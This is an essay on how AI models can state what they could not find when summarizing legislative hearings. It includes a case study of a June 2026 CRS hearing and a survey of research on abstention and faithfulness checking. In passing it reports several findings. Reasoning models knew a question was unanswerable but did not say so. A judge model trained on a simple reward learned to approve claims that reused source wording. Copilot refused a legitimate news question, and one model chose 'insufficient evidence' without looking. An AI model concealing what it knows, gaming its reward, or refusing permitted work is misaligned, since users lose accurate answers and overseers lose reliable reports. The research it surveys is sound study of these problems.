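When an assistant can't establish something that matters to its answer, it should say what is missing, explain how that limits the answer, and tell the user where to look. A sentence or two that does this is a gap statement. Answers about recent hearings often need one because much of the record is published later.

### The gaps that matter

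A summary needn't list everything the assistant failed to find. A missing disclosure form, for example, rarely affects an answer about a quarrel between a witness and a member. The six gaps below usually affect the answer.

| Gap | Effect on the answer | Example wording |
|---|---|---|
| No full record found | The answer describes other people's accounts of the hearing | "I found news reports but no video or transcript. The committee's YouTube channel is the likeliest place for the full video." |
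| Only part of the proceeding seen | The assistant can't say what nobody mentioned, or how a dispute ended | "This covers the first 90 minutes of a three-hour hearing. The rest is in the committee's video, which I could not process." |
| One side's sources only | One party chose the quotations and described its opponents | "I found only Democratic members' posts about this hearing. Republican statements may be on the committee's main website, which I could not open." |
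| Captions not checked against video | Names and exact words may be wrong | "These quotations come from automatic captions. Check the video at 1:12:40 before repeating them." |
| Event too recent | Corrections and replies may still be coming | "The hearing ended two hours ago, and I found little coverage. The committee should post the written testimony by tomorrow." |
| Unclear whether it took place | The assistant can't describe it in the past tense | "The committee scheduled this hearing for July 1, but I found nothing showing that it met. The House Committee Repository would list a postponement." |

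The last wording would have suited the postponed hearing of July 2026, which two assistants treated as having happened.

An assistant can also create a gap itself by cutting off a transcript that is too long for its model. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) reports that 23.9 percent of the transcripts in a collection of European Parliament sessions were cut off this way, and that on average 65 percent of a shortened transcript remained. The official minutes used as training examples still covered the whole session, so the model learned to write about things that weren't in its input. An assistant's software should therefore record how much of the transcript the model received.

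A general disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes, so check important information", applies equally to answers based on one clip and answers based on the full transcript. The user can't learn from it which part of an answer is weak or where to check it. Some researchers have set a stricter standard for their systems. In *Don't Scroll Back* (2026), a study of summarizing conversations as they happen, the instructions for labeling gaps require the missing content to be "specific and concrete" and rule out broad topics. *PassiveQA* (2026) describes a question-answering system that, before the language model writes the reply, identifies why it can't answer. The user then learns whether the subject is absent from the database or present without the necessary detail. The system's fallback message is less helpful, because it suggests that the user "consult a specialised source" without naming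 one.

A statement that information is missing can itself be false. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025), the companion to the broadcasters' 2025 audit, gives an example in which Perplexity said that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had no information on a subject it had covered. In another answer, Perplexity found nothing about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't made one. "I found no transcript" is safer than "there is no transcript", because it describes only the assistant's search. An assistant that has read only half a hearing likewise can't say that nobody raised a subject.

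### Three answers about one hearing

In this fictional example, a House subcommittee holds a hearing on crop insurance. Representative Hale, from the majority, posts a 35-second clip with the caption "Hale DESTROYS insurance chief", and a user pastes it and asks what happened. If the assistant has the full transcript, it could answer:

> The subcommittee spent most of this two-hour hearing on late payments to farmers. In your clip, Rep. Hale asks whether the agency paid claims on unplanted land, and its administrator, Dana Ortiz, says, "Yes, we did." Ortiz added that the agency made those payments in error and had recovered most of the money. Rep. Lund, from the minority, later asked about staffing, and Ortiz said that a third of inspector jobs were vacant. "DESTROYS" is the opinion of whoever wrote the clip's caption. I used a caption transcript and checked the quotation against the video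 at 1:04:10.

Only the official transcript is missing. The assistant has checked the quotation against the video, so a warning about the missing transcript would add little.

If it has found only clips from both sides, it knows much less:

> I found two clips of this hearing, one from Rep. Hale and one from Rep. Lund, but no full video or transcript. In both, administrator Dana Ortiz answers "Yes, we did" when asked whether her agency paid claims on unplanted land. Lund's clip continues, and Ortiz says the agency has recovered most of the money. The clips cover about two minutes, so I can't tell you what else the hearing dealt with. The committee's YouTube channel is the most likely place to find the full video.

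Two opposing offices posted clips of the same answer, which is good evidence that Ortiz gave it. But both offices chose to post the quarrel, and neither clip has anything about the late payments that took up most of the hearing.

With only Hale's clip, the answer should be narrower still:

> Rep. Hale posted this clip, in which he asks administrator Dana Ortiz whether her agency paid crop insurance claims on unplanted land. She says, "Yes, we did," and the clip ends. I found no other account of the hearing, so I don't know whether she explained the payments or whether anyone challenged him. The committee's YouTube channel is the most likely place to find the full video, which would show what she said next.

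This answer still gives the user the question, the reply and the point where the clip stops. It also tells the user that the clip comes from one of the participants, whereas only one answer in NewsGuard's audit described a cited site as partisan.

An assistant can't fix a one-sided set of sources by trying to write neutrally. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, added true but one-sided documents to the collection that four models searched to answer 210 controversial questions. All four models' answers shifted toward the favored side, and in tests that varied the share of one-sided documents, the shift grew with that share. The researchers point out that an instruction to be balanced can't add the missing side's arguments, and that a standard faithfulness score can miss the problem. Their remedy is to give the model two supporting documents, two opposing ones and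 a neutral one. This works only if the search has found all three kinds.

### Partial answers and refusals

A partial answer is better than a refusal whenever the sources settle part of what the user asked. If a user wants to know who testified, what the secretary said about tariffs and how the committee voted, the assistant may be able to answer the first question from the notice and the second from the video. It should answer those and say that it couldn't find the vote. Yezza and colleagues count refusals of legitimate news questions as failures. In one of their examples, Copilot was asked about a Norwegian doctor accused of abusing patients, a case that was among the country's biggest news stories, and called the topic "off-limits".

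The assistant should not characterize an event when it has seen too little of it. One clip can support "Ortiz said yes" but not "Ortiz was evasive", "the hearing was chaotic" or "the Republicans had no answer". If something in the unseen part of the hearing could prove a statement wrong, the assistant should limit the statement to the clip or leave it out. If the assistant can't confirm that the event took place, it should describe only the plan for it.

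Who won is a matter of opinion, even with a complete transcript. The assistant can report who claimed victory and which questions the witness did and didn't answer.

### Do models notice that something is missing?

Much of the recent work builds on *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which defines context as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in it. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory material doesn't qualify. The answer doesn't have to be true, because a system in use usually has no answer key. This is a problem with partisan sources. A post saying that Rubio "SHREDS" Lieu would arguably be sufficient context for the question "Who won the exchange?", so an assistant could have sufficient context and still need to warn the user about the source.

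Joren and colleagues found that models declined to give a definite answer less often when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined on 84.1 percent of questions without documents and 52 percent with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure fell from 100 to 18.6 percent. Some of this drop is desirable, since many of the documents contained the answer. But the models also frequently gave wrong answers when the documents were insufficient. The tests covered questions with short answers, and the researchers acknowledged that summarization might work differently.

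The next year, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention 24 percent worse on average, and models sometimes gave a definite final answer even when their reasoning included doubts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models could internally recognize that a problem had no solution without telling the user. *AbstentionBench* counted caveats and partial answers as abstention, so a model could have passed by adding a statement of what it could not establish.

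Those models are now old, but experiments from late 2026 show that the problem persists. Partial evidence seems to be especially risky. *CLADE* (2026) compared pages that did not address a question with pages that gave only the general category of the answer. OLMo 2, a small model, abstained on 45 percent of questions with the first kind of page but only 18.1 percent with the second, and many of the extra answers were wrong. A clip from the right hearing is also partial evidence, so an assistant that finds one may be more likely to guess than an assistant that finds nothing.

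*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes the experiment most like a request for a summary. Each question had three parts, and the reference material usually covered only one or two. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71 percent of the missing parts, and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90 percent. Mohammadi then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the models to answer only from the material and to say which parts it didn't cover. The rates fell to zero and 6 percent.

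The remaining fault was overstatement. For example, when the material said that most programs required a test score of 6.5, a model might answer that the required score was 6.5. A summary of a hearing could make the same mistake by turning "several members questioned the figure" into "members rejected the figure". One AI judge found added claims in 2 and 8 percent of the parts that the material covered, while a stronger judge found 17 and 19 percent in the same answers. The study had only 30 cases, all by one author, so the size of the improvement is more convincing than the exact rates.

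Telling a model to abstain when it lacks evidence is less effective for some stronger models that run their own searches. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) took a search index of Wikipedia and removed the passages needed to answer 557 questions. The search tool still returned its best matches, as such tools normally do. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 abstained on 0.4 to 2.3 percent of the questions. When instructed to answer "unknown" if they lacked evidence, they still abstained on only 11 to 21 percent.

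Part of the explanation is that these two models could often answer from their training alone. Without any supporting passage, they were right on 28 to 42 percent of the questions, depending on the model and the set of questions. A model's training can't cover a hearing that took place after it ended, so the same tendency could produce far more wrong answers about such a hearing. The models might instead abstain more when their training didn't cover the subject, but this experiment can't show whether they would.

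The researchers also changed the search tool so that it reported finding nothing reliable. This barely affected Opus and Sonnet, but it raised average abstention from 24 to 84 percent for Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. A softer warning placed above the irrelevant passages had little effect. Developers who want an assistant to state gaps honestly therefore have to test the wording and placement of such messages on the model they use.

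Offering "insufficient evidence" as a possible answer also helps. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), Claude models kept giving the original answer in 77 percent of cases after the researchers withdrew the data behind it, but in 31 percent when they had this option. Some models then choose the option too readily. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of reading satellite images, GPT-6 Astra chose it in 38.8 percent of runs on one type of answerable question, after a median of two tool calls and mostly without looking at an image. An assistant makes the same mistake if it reports that a transcript is missing without opening the committee's video page. An assistant should have to list where it searched before it reports a gap.

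Models also have trouble disclosing that their sources disagree. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, gave a very small model pairs of documents with incompatible answers and told it to describe the conflict. It did so in 35.3 percent of cases and otherwise usually gave one of the two answers. Larger models can do much better. Claude Sonnet 4 caught every contradiction in *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), although it also had the highest rate of abstaining when it should have answered, about 26 percent.

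A confident answer earlier in the conversation can also make an assistant less likely to abstain. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found that one model's abstention rate fell by 31.9 percentage points after such an answer when the new evidence was neutral. An assistant that has already told a user who "won" should go back to its sources before answering a follow-up question.

### Do readers pay attention?

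One objection to gap statements is that people skip them, and another is that they make every answer sound doubtful. Both have some support.

Stated confidence has only small effects on readers. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 American adults each looked at a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or medicine. Some versions had a confidence rating, source icons or both. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Once they learned whether the answer was correct, the type of label no longer mattered. Trust fell furthest when a wrong answer had carried a high-confidence label.

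People seem more interested in sources than in confidence ratings. In the researchers' survey of 1,000 chatbot users, reviewing the AI's sources was among the most common ways of checking an answer, and asking the AI how confident it was came near the bottom. People also disagree about what a rating means. One interviewee in the study took high confidence to mean the system had already double-checked the answer. An assistant that says "I saw only the clip, and the full video is on the committee's channel" leaves less room for misunderstanding than one that says "70 percent confident".

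Records of real conversations also suggest that caveats have a modest effect. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analyzed 489,283 exchanges with chatbots. Users were about 10 percent more likely to ask for evidence or confirmation, relative to carrying on, after an answer that expressed uncertainty, and about 23 percent more likely after one that suggested checking. These are correlations, and the records don't show whether anyone opened a source. Users often had no source to open, because nearly a third of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33 percent contained a written web address.

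The objection about doubt is strongest against vague hedging. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept the AI's answers, but no more accurate. If every sentence contains "may" or "reportedly", the reader can't tell the solid claims from the weak ones. But *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a study in which a medium level of stated uncertainty increased trust.

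A long explanation of the uncertainty may not be worth the space. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were less confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was low, but explaining the uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the system.

None of these studies tested telling the user which transcript is missing and where to find it, so the case for doing so rests partly on common sense. The evidence does favor keeping such statements short and including them only when the gap affects the answer. If the gap could change the user's whole impression of the event, the statement should come first. Meta AI's caveat about the false story from France came too late, in the sixth paragraph. If the gap affects only one quotation, the statement should go beside that quotation, and the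 assistant can state the rest of the answer plainly.

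## What does the method produce for one real hearing?

On June 25, 2026, the House Administration Committee questioned Karen Donfried, director of the Congressional Research Service (CRS), about artificial intelligence. CRS is the nonpartisan office in the Library of Congress that answers members' research questions and summarizes bills. Donfried said that CRS had spent two years testing AI models on bill summaries and that less than 3 percent of the results had met its standards. The "top takeaways" that the committee's Republican majority published the next day did not include the 3 percent figure.

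This was a more typical hearing than Rubio's or Fauci's. It had one witness, no recorded vote and apparently little press coverage. An assistant summarizing it would have to work from the majority's releases, one good trade report and several accounts of uneven quality.

### What a search returns

The Committee on House Administration's official notice, *The Congressional Research Service and the Future of AI-Enabled Policy Analysis* (2026), gives the date, the 10:15 a.m. start, the room and a link to the live video, but it shows only that the committee planned to meet. The best evidence that it did meet is *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026) from FedScoop, which covers government technology. The article is the fullest independent account, quoting members of both parties and including a reporter's photograph of Donfried testifying.

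The Committee on House Administration also posted the opening statement of its chairman, Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, "as prepared for delivery". Steil praises an AI tool that Representative Keith Self's office built to summarize bills, and says running an analysis costs less than a dollar. A machine-written article, Citizen Portal's *Chair urges CRS to balance bold AI innovation with impartial, trusted analysis* (2026), covers the spoken version. The two match closely, so Steil probably read out most of his text. But "floor strategies" in the prepared statement became "floor staff strategies" in the article, and "technology adoption" became "technological adaptation". Either Steil departed from his text or the software transcribed him wrongly. The article also reports him noting that such tools raise questions for CRS and committee oversight, which isn't in the prepared statement, and the video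 would show what he actually said in all three places.

The majority's takeaways, published by the Committee on House Administration, reproduce Donfried's exchanges with Steil, Laurel Lee of Florida and Stephanie Bice of Oklahoma, all Republicans. The quotations look reliable because Bice's question about building a custom language model appears word for word in both the majority's release and one of Citizen Portal's articles.

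The headings above the exchanges are much less reliable:

- Under "CRS Leveraging AI While Maintaining High Standards", Steil asks about AI, but Donfried's answer covers deadlines, accuracy and confidentiality and never mentions it.
- Under "Utilizing AI to Better Serve Constituents", she advises offices to go to CRS first, because she isn't confident that AI models can produce accurate analysis.
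- Under "Building an LLM to Provide Bill Summaries" (an LLM is a large language model), she describes a tool for spotting which bills are about to reach the House floor. Training a model on legislative data would come later, if the Library gets the money.

An assistant that relied on the headings would report that CRS was using AI to serve constituents and building its own language model. Donfried's answers don't support either statement.

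The release also starts partway through Lee's questioning. Citizen Portal's *Rep. Lee presses CRS on AI; CRS official highlights data tools* (2026) covers the earlier part, in which Lee mentioned the "unsatisfactory response" of the language models and asked where AI had worked. Donfried said it speeds up the coding of interactive graphics. She also described five data models, on subjects from health insurance prices to student loans, and a tool that sorts public comments on regulations by sentiment. The majority therefore cut both a Republican's reference to the poor test results and CRS's examples of success. These cuts look more like editing for length than an attempt to make AI look better or worse, though the absence of every Democrat is harder to explain that way.

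A search found no release from the committee's Democrats about this hearing and no written testimony from Donfried. The only file attached to the committee's hearing page is the notice. Two sensible places to look for the testimony are the House Committee Repository and the Democrats' own site, which has carried a witness's statement for another hearing, Ward's *Written Testimony of House Digital Service Director Ken Ward*.

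A search for the hearing's title also returns *Reimagining CRS In the AI Era*, which the American Governance Institute (AGI, 2026) published two days before the hearing. AGI is an advocacy group that had written to the committee asking it to press CRS for more timely analysis and more usable data. The letter is good evidence of what AGI wanted from the hearing, but an assistant could easily mistake AGI's requests for the committee's conclusions.

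### Wrong names, a wrong date and added commentary

Citizen Portal's *Mr. Griffith presses witnesses on AI political bias, cites Washington Post study* (2026) misnames Donfried as "Dr. Don Fritz". It describes Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, citing Dr. Fritz's call for caution, and then an unidentified witness agreeing with Griffith that skepticism is needed. Dr. Fritz and the unidentified witness are both Donfried. An assistant that trusted the article could report that two experts had urged caution at a hearing with only one witness.

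The same article misnames Kevin Schaul, a Washington Post journalist, as "Kevin Shaw". Other articles on the site call Donfried "he", Laurel Lee "J. Lee", and the full committee a subcommittee. Most of these errors are easy to catch, since the majority's release lists Donfried as the only witness and the notice describes a full committee hearing. Citizen Portal warns at the top of each article that AI makes mistakes and refers readers to the video. For this hearing, its articles are useful for finding exchanges that nobody else reported, but they are poor evidence of who took part in them.

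Govly's *The Congressional Research Service and the Future of AI-Enabled Policy Analysis* (2026), a short summary on a third-party site, wrongly dates the hearing June 26 in its text. Its heading, the hearing notice and the press reports all give June 25. The mistake may have come from the majority's takeaways, which came out the day after the hearing and open with "Yesterday".

Govly also says that the committee "expressed support" for continued investment in AI tools. Individual members may well have done so, but no account describes a vote or a joint statement. House Administration doesn't decide CRS's budget, and the Library had taken its request to an appropriations subcommittee in March.

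Even FedScoop's article needs careful reading. It mentions that Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, said most staff use AI after one of her amendment summaries was found to contain the words "Claude responded", but she said this the day before the hearing. Greg Murphy, a North Carolina Republican, did tell the hearing that he had asked an AI whether it should replace CRS and that it had answered "probably not". FedScoop also describes lawmakers as "stunned" by the test results, in quotation marks, but doesn't make clear who used the word, so a summary can leave it out.

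Legis1, a congressional news site, gives details of the CRS test that the other accounts lack, but it mixes them with its own views. It presents the hearing as exposing a gap between the Trump administration's ambitions for AI and technical reality, a theme that the other accounts don't attribute to anyone in the room. It also says that critics find CRS too risk-averse, but the one source it names, First Branch Forecast, had instead asked whether Congress or the big AI companies should own the technology.

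### How much money did CRS ask for?

FedScoop reported that CRS wanted $1.6 million, and Citizen Portal's *CRS seeks $3.5 million to modernize tools and use AI* (2026) gave a larger figure in its headline. In March, Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026) had reported a request for $5.4 million. The tables in the Library of Congress' *Fiscal 2027 Budget Justification* (2026) explain two of these figures.

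| Requested amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $5.446 million | An AI platform for the whole Library |
| $1.622 million | CRS's share of that platform, including five staff |
| $3.629 million | Pay and price increases at CRS |
| −$1.278 million | A program, with five staff, moving from CRS to the Law Library |
| $3.973 million | CRS's net increase: 1.622 + 3.629 − 1.278 |

So the $1.6 million is part of the $5.4 million. FedScoop adds that CRS wants it every year, which matters because most of it would presumably pay salaries.

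None of the rows is $3.5 million. According to Citizen Portal, CRS described a "programmatic increase" of that size, with $1.6 million for AI and most of the rest for additional staff and research materials. In the budget tables, the AI money is the only program increase for CRS. Donfried may have been giving a rough figure for CRS's overall increase, which would include the $1.6 million, as Citizen Portal reports. Or the software may have transcribed the number incorrectly.

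The description of the remainder doesn't fit the tables very well either. CRS would still have 641 funded positions, since it would gain five for AI and lose five to the Law Library. It used only 591 of them in fiscal 2025, so "additional staff" could mean filling vacancies. Until someone checks the video, a summary should give the $1.6 million and leave out the $3.5 million.

### What CRS found when it tested AI

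Donfried said that CRS had tested six models over two years. FedScoop reports that the test covered about 1,000 bills, and Legis1 reports 3,000 AI-generated summaries. Both figures could be right if CRS collected about three summaries per bill. Six models summarizing every bill would have produced about 6,000, so either the models handled different numbers of bills or one of the figures is imprecise. If there were 3,000 summaries, fewer than 90 met the standards.

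Those standards covered accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. Govly mentions only accuracy, saying the models "only met accuracy standards about 3% of the time", and Legis1 does the same in its first sentence, though it lists all four standards later. This changes the finding, because a summary with no factual errors could still fail for dwelling on a minor provision or reading badly. If the standards were independent, a model could pass each one 41 percent of the time and still pass all four less than 3 percent of the time. Real standards overlap, so the actual rates were probably different, but the 3 percent figure doesn't measure how often the summaries were accurate.

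None of the accounts explains who did the grading, or how many of CRS's own summaries would have passed the same review. Donfried also had an interest in the result, since poor results from existing models supported her request for money for specialist staff and a more specialized model. There's no sign that CRS skewed the test, but a summary that reports the finding should mention the request too.

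CRS doesn't appear to have said which models it used. Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (March 2024) reported that the service was developing five generative models to summarize bills. Robert Newlen, then its interim director, told a House panel he hoped to put them to use soon. If the two-year test grew out of that project, some of the results come from 2024 models, which are far weaker than those of late 2026.

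Newlen, who was acting Librarian of Congress by March 2026, told appropriators in *Statement of Robert R. Newlen* (2026) that bill summaries were the top priority among the Library's AI experiments, and that having to use existing public models constrained the work. Legis1's *Library of Congress Budget Hearing Spotlights Cybersecurity Gaps, AI Ambitions* (2026) quotes him as saying that some models had been successful and some had not.

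That is hard to reconcile with Donfried's figure. If each model wrote a sixth of the summaries and all the passing ones came from a single model, less than 18 percent of that model's summaries would have passed. Newlen may have used "successful" to mean something weaker than meeting all of CRS's standards, or he may have been thinking of models that did well on part of the task.

Newer models may do much better. According to Legis1, CRS will spend the 12 months of fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, comparing ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot, so results are unlikely before the autumn of 2027. Until then, an assistant should describe the 3 percent as the result of CRS's test, not as a general measure of what AI can do. It should be equally careful not to treat the tool from Self's office as proof that AI can help members. Steil's prepared text presents the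 tool as early proof of this, but the only performance figure he gives is its cost.

CRS keeps trying because it has a backlog. Citizen Portal reports that about 12 analysts write the summaries, that members introduce roughly 17,000 bills in a typical cycle, and that CRS summarizes about 97 percent of the bills that reach the floor. FedScoop also reports that CRS mostly needs help with the bills that don't. Citizen Portal's article is machine-written, so its numbers need checking before anyone quotes them.

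### Griffith and the Washington Post test

Griffith told the hearing that on political questions OpenAI "came back 80% of the time with a left leaning argument", according to Citizen Portal's version of his words. He was citing Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), a Washington Post article that he asked to include in the record.

For the article, the Post asked six AI models more than two dozen political questions and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Eighty percent of the answers from OpenAI's model contained only left-leaning arguments, so Griffith had the number right.

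Griffith's wording was a little loose. He said the answers contained "a left leaning argument", which is also true of answers that present both sides. The Post's finding was stronger, because it said these answers contained only a left-leaning argument. But the finding comes from a small set of questions, and Griffith seemed to apply it to political questions in general. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives percentages for each model that are all consistent with a set of 30 questions, so the 80 percent would be 24 answers.

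It's fair to object that 30 words leave little room for a second view, but the limit can't be the whole explanation, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers under the same limit. Anthropic told the Post that the tests didn't reflect how most people use its products, and OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings.

Griffith also asked whether the politics of the people who train the models could explain the results. Schaul mentions several ways a slant can enter a model, including the text it learns from, the workers who rate its answers and the company's instructions. The Post measured only the answers, so its test doesn't show which of these was responsible. A summary should report the possible role of the trainers' politics as a question Griffith raised.

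A syndicated copy of Schaul's article is dated June 26, the day after the hearing, which could mislead an assistant into thinking Griffith could not have cited the article. AInauten News' *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) links to the Post's original, whose address contains the date June 24. OpenAI sent its reply after the article first appeared, so the version Griffith submitted may not have included the reply.

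### Two summaries

Suppose a user asks what happened at the June 25 hearing on CRS and AI. With nothing but the majority's takeaways, an assistant could answer:

> The House Administration Committee questioned Karen Donfried, director of the Congressional Research Service (CRS), about AI. Rep. Stephanie Bice (R-Okla.) said that CRS had tested six AI models on summarizing bills and that they were not successful. Donfried said CRS was now looking at using AI for smaller steps, such as identifying bills that are headed for the House floor. It could train a model on legislative data if the Library of Congress gets funding. She told Rep. Laurel Lee (R-Fla.) that she was "not confident in the accuracy of AI models to produce analysis for you." I found only three exchanges, chosen by the committee's Republican majority and all with Republican members. I can't tell you what Democrats said or what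 else the hearing covered. The committee's page for the hearing should have the full video.

With the fuller set of sources, but still without the video, it could answer:

> The House Administration Committee questioned Karen Donfried, director of the Congressional Research Service (CRS), about AI. FedScoop reports that she described a two-year test of six AI models on about 1,000 bills, in which less than 3 percent of the results met CRS's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. I couldn't find out which models CRS tested, so newer ones may do better. Donfried asked for $1.6 million a year for five AI and data specialists and a more specialized, confidential model. She said AI already helps CRS write code for graphics and analyze public comments on regulations, but she advised offices to "go to CRS first" for help with constituents' questions. Rep. Joe Morelle of New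 York, the committee's senior Democrat, said AI should "never, ever replace" CRS's analysts. Rep. Julie Johnson (D-Texas) warned against "a false sense of security" about its accuracy. Rep. Morgan Griffith (R-Va.) raised political bias, saying that OpenAI gave "a left leaning argument" 80 percent of the time in a Washington Post test. (This context is from outside the hearing. The Post found only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of the OpenAI model's answers, which it limited to 30 words, and OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings.) In his prepared opening, Chairman Bryan Steil (R-Wis.) praised a House office's low-cost AI tool for summarizing bills. I worked from news reports, AI-written articles and the majority's releases. I found no written testimony, full transcript or statement from the committee's Democrats, and I haven't checked the quotations against the video, which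 is linked on the committee's page for the hearing.

Both summaries report that the test went badly, but the first has to attribute this to Bice because, in the majority's release, Donfried answers Bice's question without repeating the result. Bice gives no percentage, so a reader of the first summary can't tell whether the models nearly succeeded or almost always failed.

The first summary omits the money for a similar reason. Donfried mentions funding in the release but gives no amount, so the reader learns that a custom model depends on money but not that she came with a specific request.

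The first summary also gives the false impression that CRS has found hardly any use for AI. She described the graphics and the comment tool in a part of Lee's questioning that the majority cut. The second summary takes those examples from FedScoop and Citizen Portal, which agree on them. It takes the advice to "go to CRS first" from the majority's release, which has the fullest version of that answer.

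Adding the Democrats changes the account less than one might expect. Johnson and Griffith both wanted Congress to be wary of AI's answers, and Morelle and Donfried said AI shouldn't replace CRS's staff. The hearing doesn't seem to have split along party lines, but nobody could learn that from a release that quotes only one party. Someone reading the first summary might reasonably guess that the Democrats had objected to something.

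The first summary has no correction like the one beside Griffith's remark because the majority didn't include his questioning. The summary labels Steil's praise for the House office's tool as prepared text because the assistant hasn't confirmed that he delivered it.

The gap statements differ because the two summaries have different risks. The first summary's main weakness is that one party selected everything in it, though its quotations are probably sound. The second uses a wider range of sources, but some of its wording depends on a reporter's notes or on software that got the witness's name wrong. Griffith's quotation most needs checking because it appears only in the article that refers to "Dr. Don Fritz".

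The committee didn't decide whether CRS got the money, and neither summary covers it. After a later hearing on legislative data, First Branch Forecast reported that the House's spending bill, as it then stood, mostly left out investments of this kind, including the Library's in-house AI model. If the user asks what came of the request, an assistant should add that report and its date.

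## How can each statement in a summary be checked against a transcript?

The usual method is to split the summary into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be judged separately. For each claim, a person or a program looks for the relevant passage in the transcript and decides whether the transcript supports the claim, contradicts it, or doesn't address it.

Here is a flawed summary of the fictional crop insurance hearing:

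> The subcommittee held a two-hour hearing on crop insurance, mostly about late payments to farmers. Rep. Hale asked whether the agency had paid claims on unplanted land. Its administrator, Dana Ortiz, said it had paid them in error and had recovered all of the money. Rep. Lund asked about staffing and said a third of inspector jobs were vacant. Ortiz promised a report by September.

It contains 12 claims:

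| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. The hearing was about crop insurance | Supported |
| 2. It lasted two hours | Supported |
| 3. Most of it concerned late payments | Supported |
| 4. Hale asked about claims on unplanted land | Supported |
| 5. Ortiz is the agency's administrator | Supported |
| 6. Ortiz said the agency paid such claims | Supported |
| 7. She said it paid them in error | Supported |
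| 8. She said it had recovered all of the money | Contradicted: she said "most" |
| 9. Lund asked about staffing | Supported |
| 10. Lund said a third of inspector jobs were vacant | Absent: Ortiz said this |
| 11. Ortiz promised a report | Supported |
| 12. She promised it by September | Absent: she gave no date |

The faithfulness score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims, which here is 9/12, or 75 percent.

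A summary is wrong if it attributes a statement to someone and the complete transcript doesn't contain it. If the checker has a transcript of only half the hearing, the statement is unconfirmed, because the speaker may have made it in the other half.

The score gives every claim equal weight, so the administrator's job title counts as much as what happened to the money. Adding four true but trivial details would raise the score to 13/16, or 81 percent, without fixing any errors. Showing an editor the three failed claims is therefore more useful than showing the percentage.

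A checker should leave claims that rely on outside knowledge out of the score and test them against their own sources. Otherwise it would penalize an assistant for correcting a false statement. In a summary of a hearing, these claims would include a member's home state and any correction marked as coming from outside the hearing. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) has a separate label for sentences that the source doesn't directly support but that outside knowledge can confirm, and its annotators had to cite a reliable web page for each one.

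Splitting a summary into claims seems to be the safest step, and judging those claims against the transcript is much harder. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had one model split 50,400 summaries into 1.1 million claims and three others check that each claim came from its summary. The researchers discarded only 0.22 percent of the claims.

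### Four kinds of checker

The simplest checkers count the words that a summary shares with its source or with a human-written summary. The false sentence "Ortiz said the agency had recovered all of the money" would score very well because it shares nine of its ten words with the true version. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, note that measures of shared wording or similar meaning often correlate poorly with human judgments of factual consistency.

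Entailment models estimate whether one text follows from another, so they might at least be able to tell "most" from "all". FactCC (2020) and SummaC (2022) were early checkers of this general kind. To check a summary of a hearing, these models need the right passage from the transcript. The answer "Yes, we did" supports a statement only when it is combined with Hale's question.

A language model can also read the transcript and a claim, then judge whether the transcript supports the claim. In 2024, MiniCheck showed that a small model trained on artificial examples could match GPT-4 at this task. The top five published systems on the main leaderboard are now "decision models", which answer a fixed question with a probability instead of writing text.

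Training can also push a judge model back toward relying on word overlap. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a small checker that scored 78.1 on a standard benchmark after training on examples of worked reasoning. When its developers trained it further with a simple reward for right answers, the score fell to 74.2, and they found the model drifting toward approving any claim that reused the document's phrasing. A checker with this flaw could approve a misleading summary of a hearing, since such summaries often reuse the transcript's phrasing.

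Researchers grade all the other checkers against labels from human annotators, but annotators make mistakes too. In principle, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found signs that annotators tend to pass a summary if most of it is right. The evidence was consistent across all five judge models on two of the four benchmarks and mixed on the other two. They also reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had labeled faithful, and found that 61 were unsupported.

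People can disagree about whether a summary is factual. In *Adapting Abstractive Summarization to Court Examinations in a Zero-Shot Setting*, Epps, Njoo and colleagues asked two judges whether summaries of courtroom questioning were factual, counting a single wrong name or attribution as a failure. The judges' agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.19 to 0.69 depending on how the researchers had formatted the transcript. This disagreement is a reason to have people judge one claim at a time.

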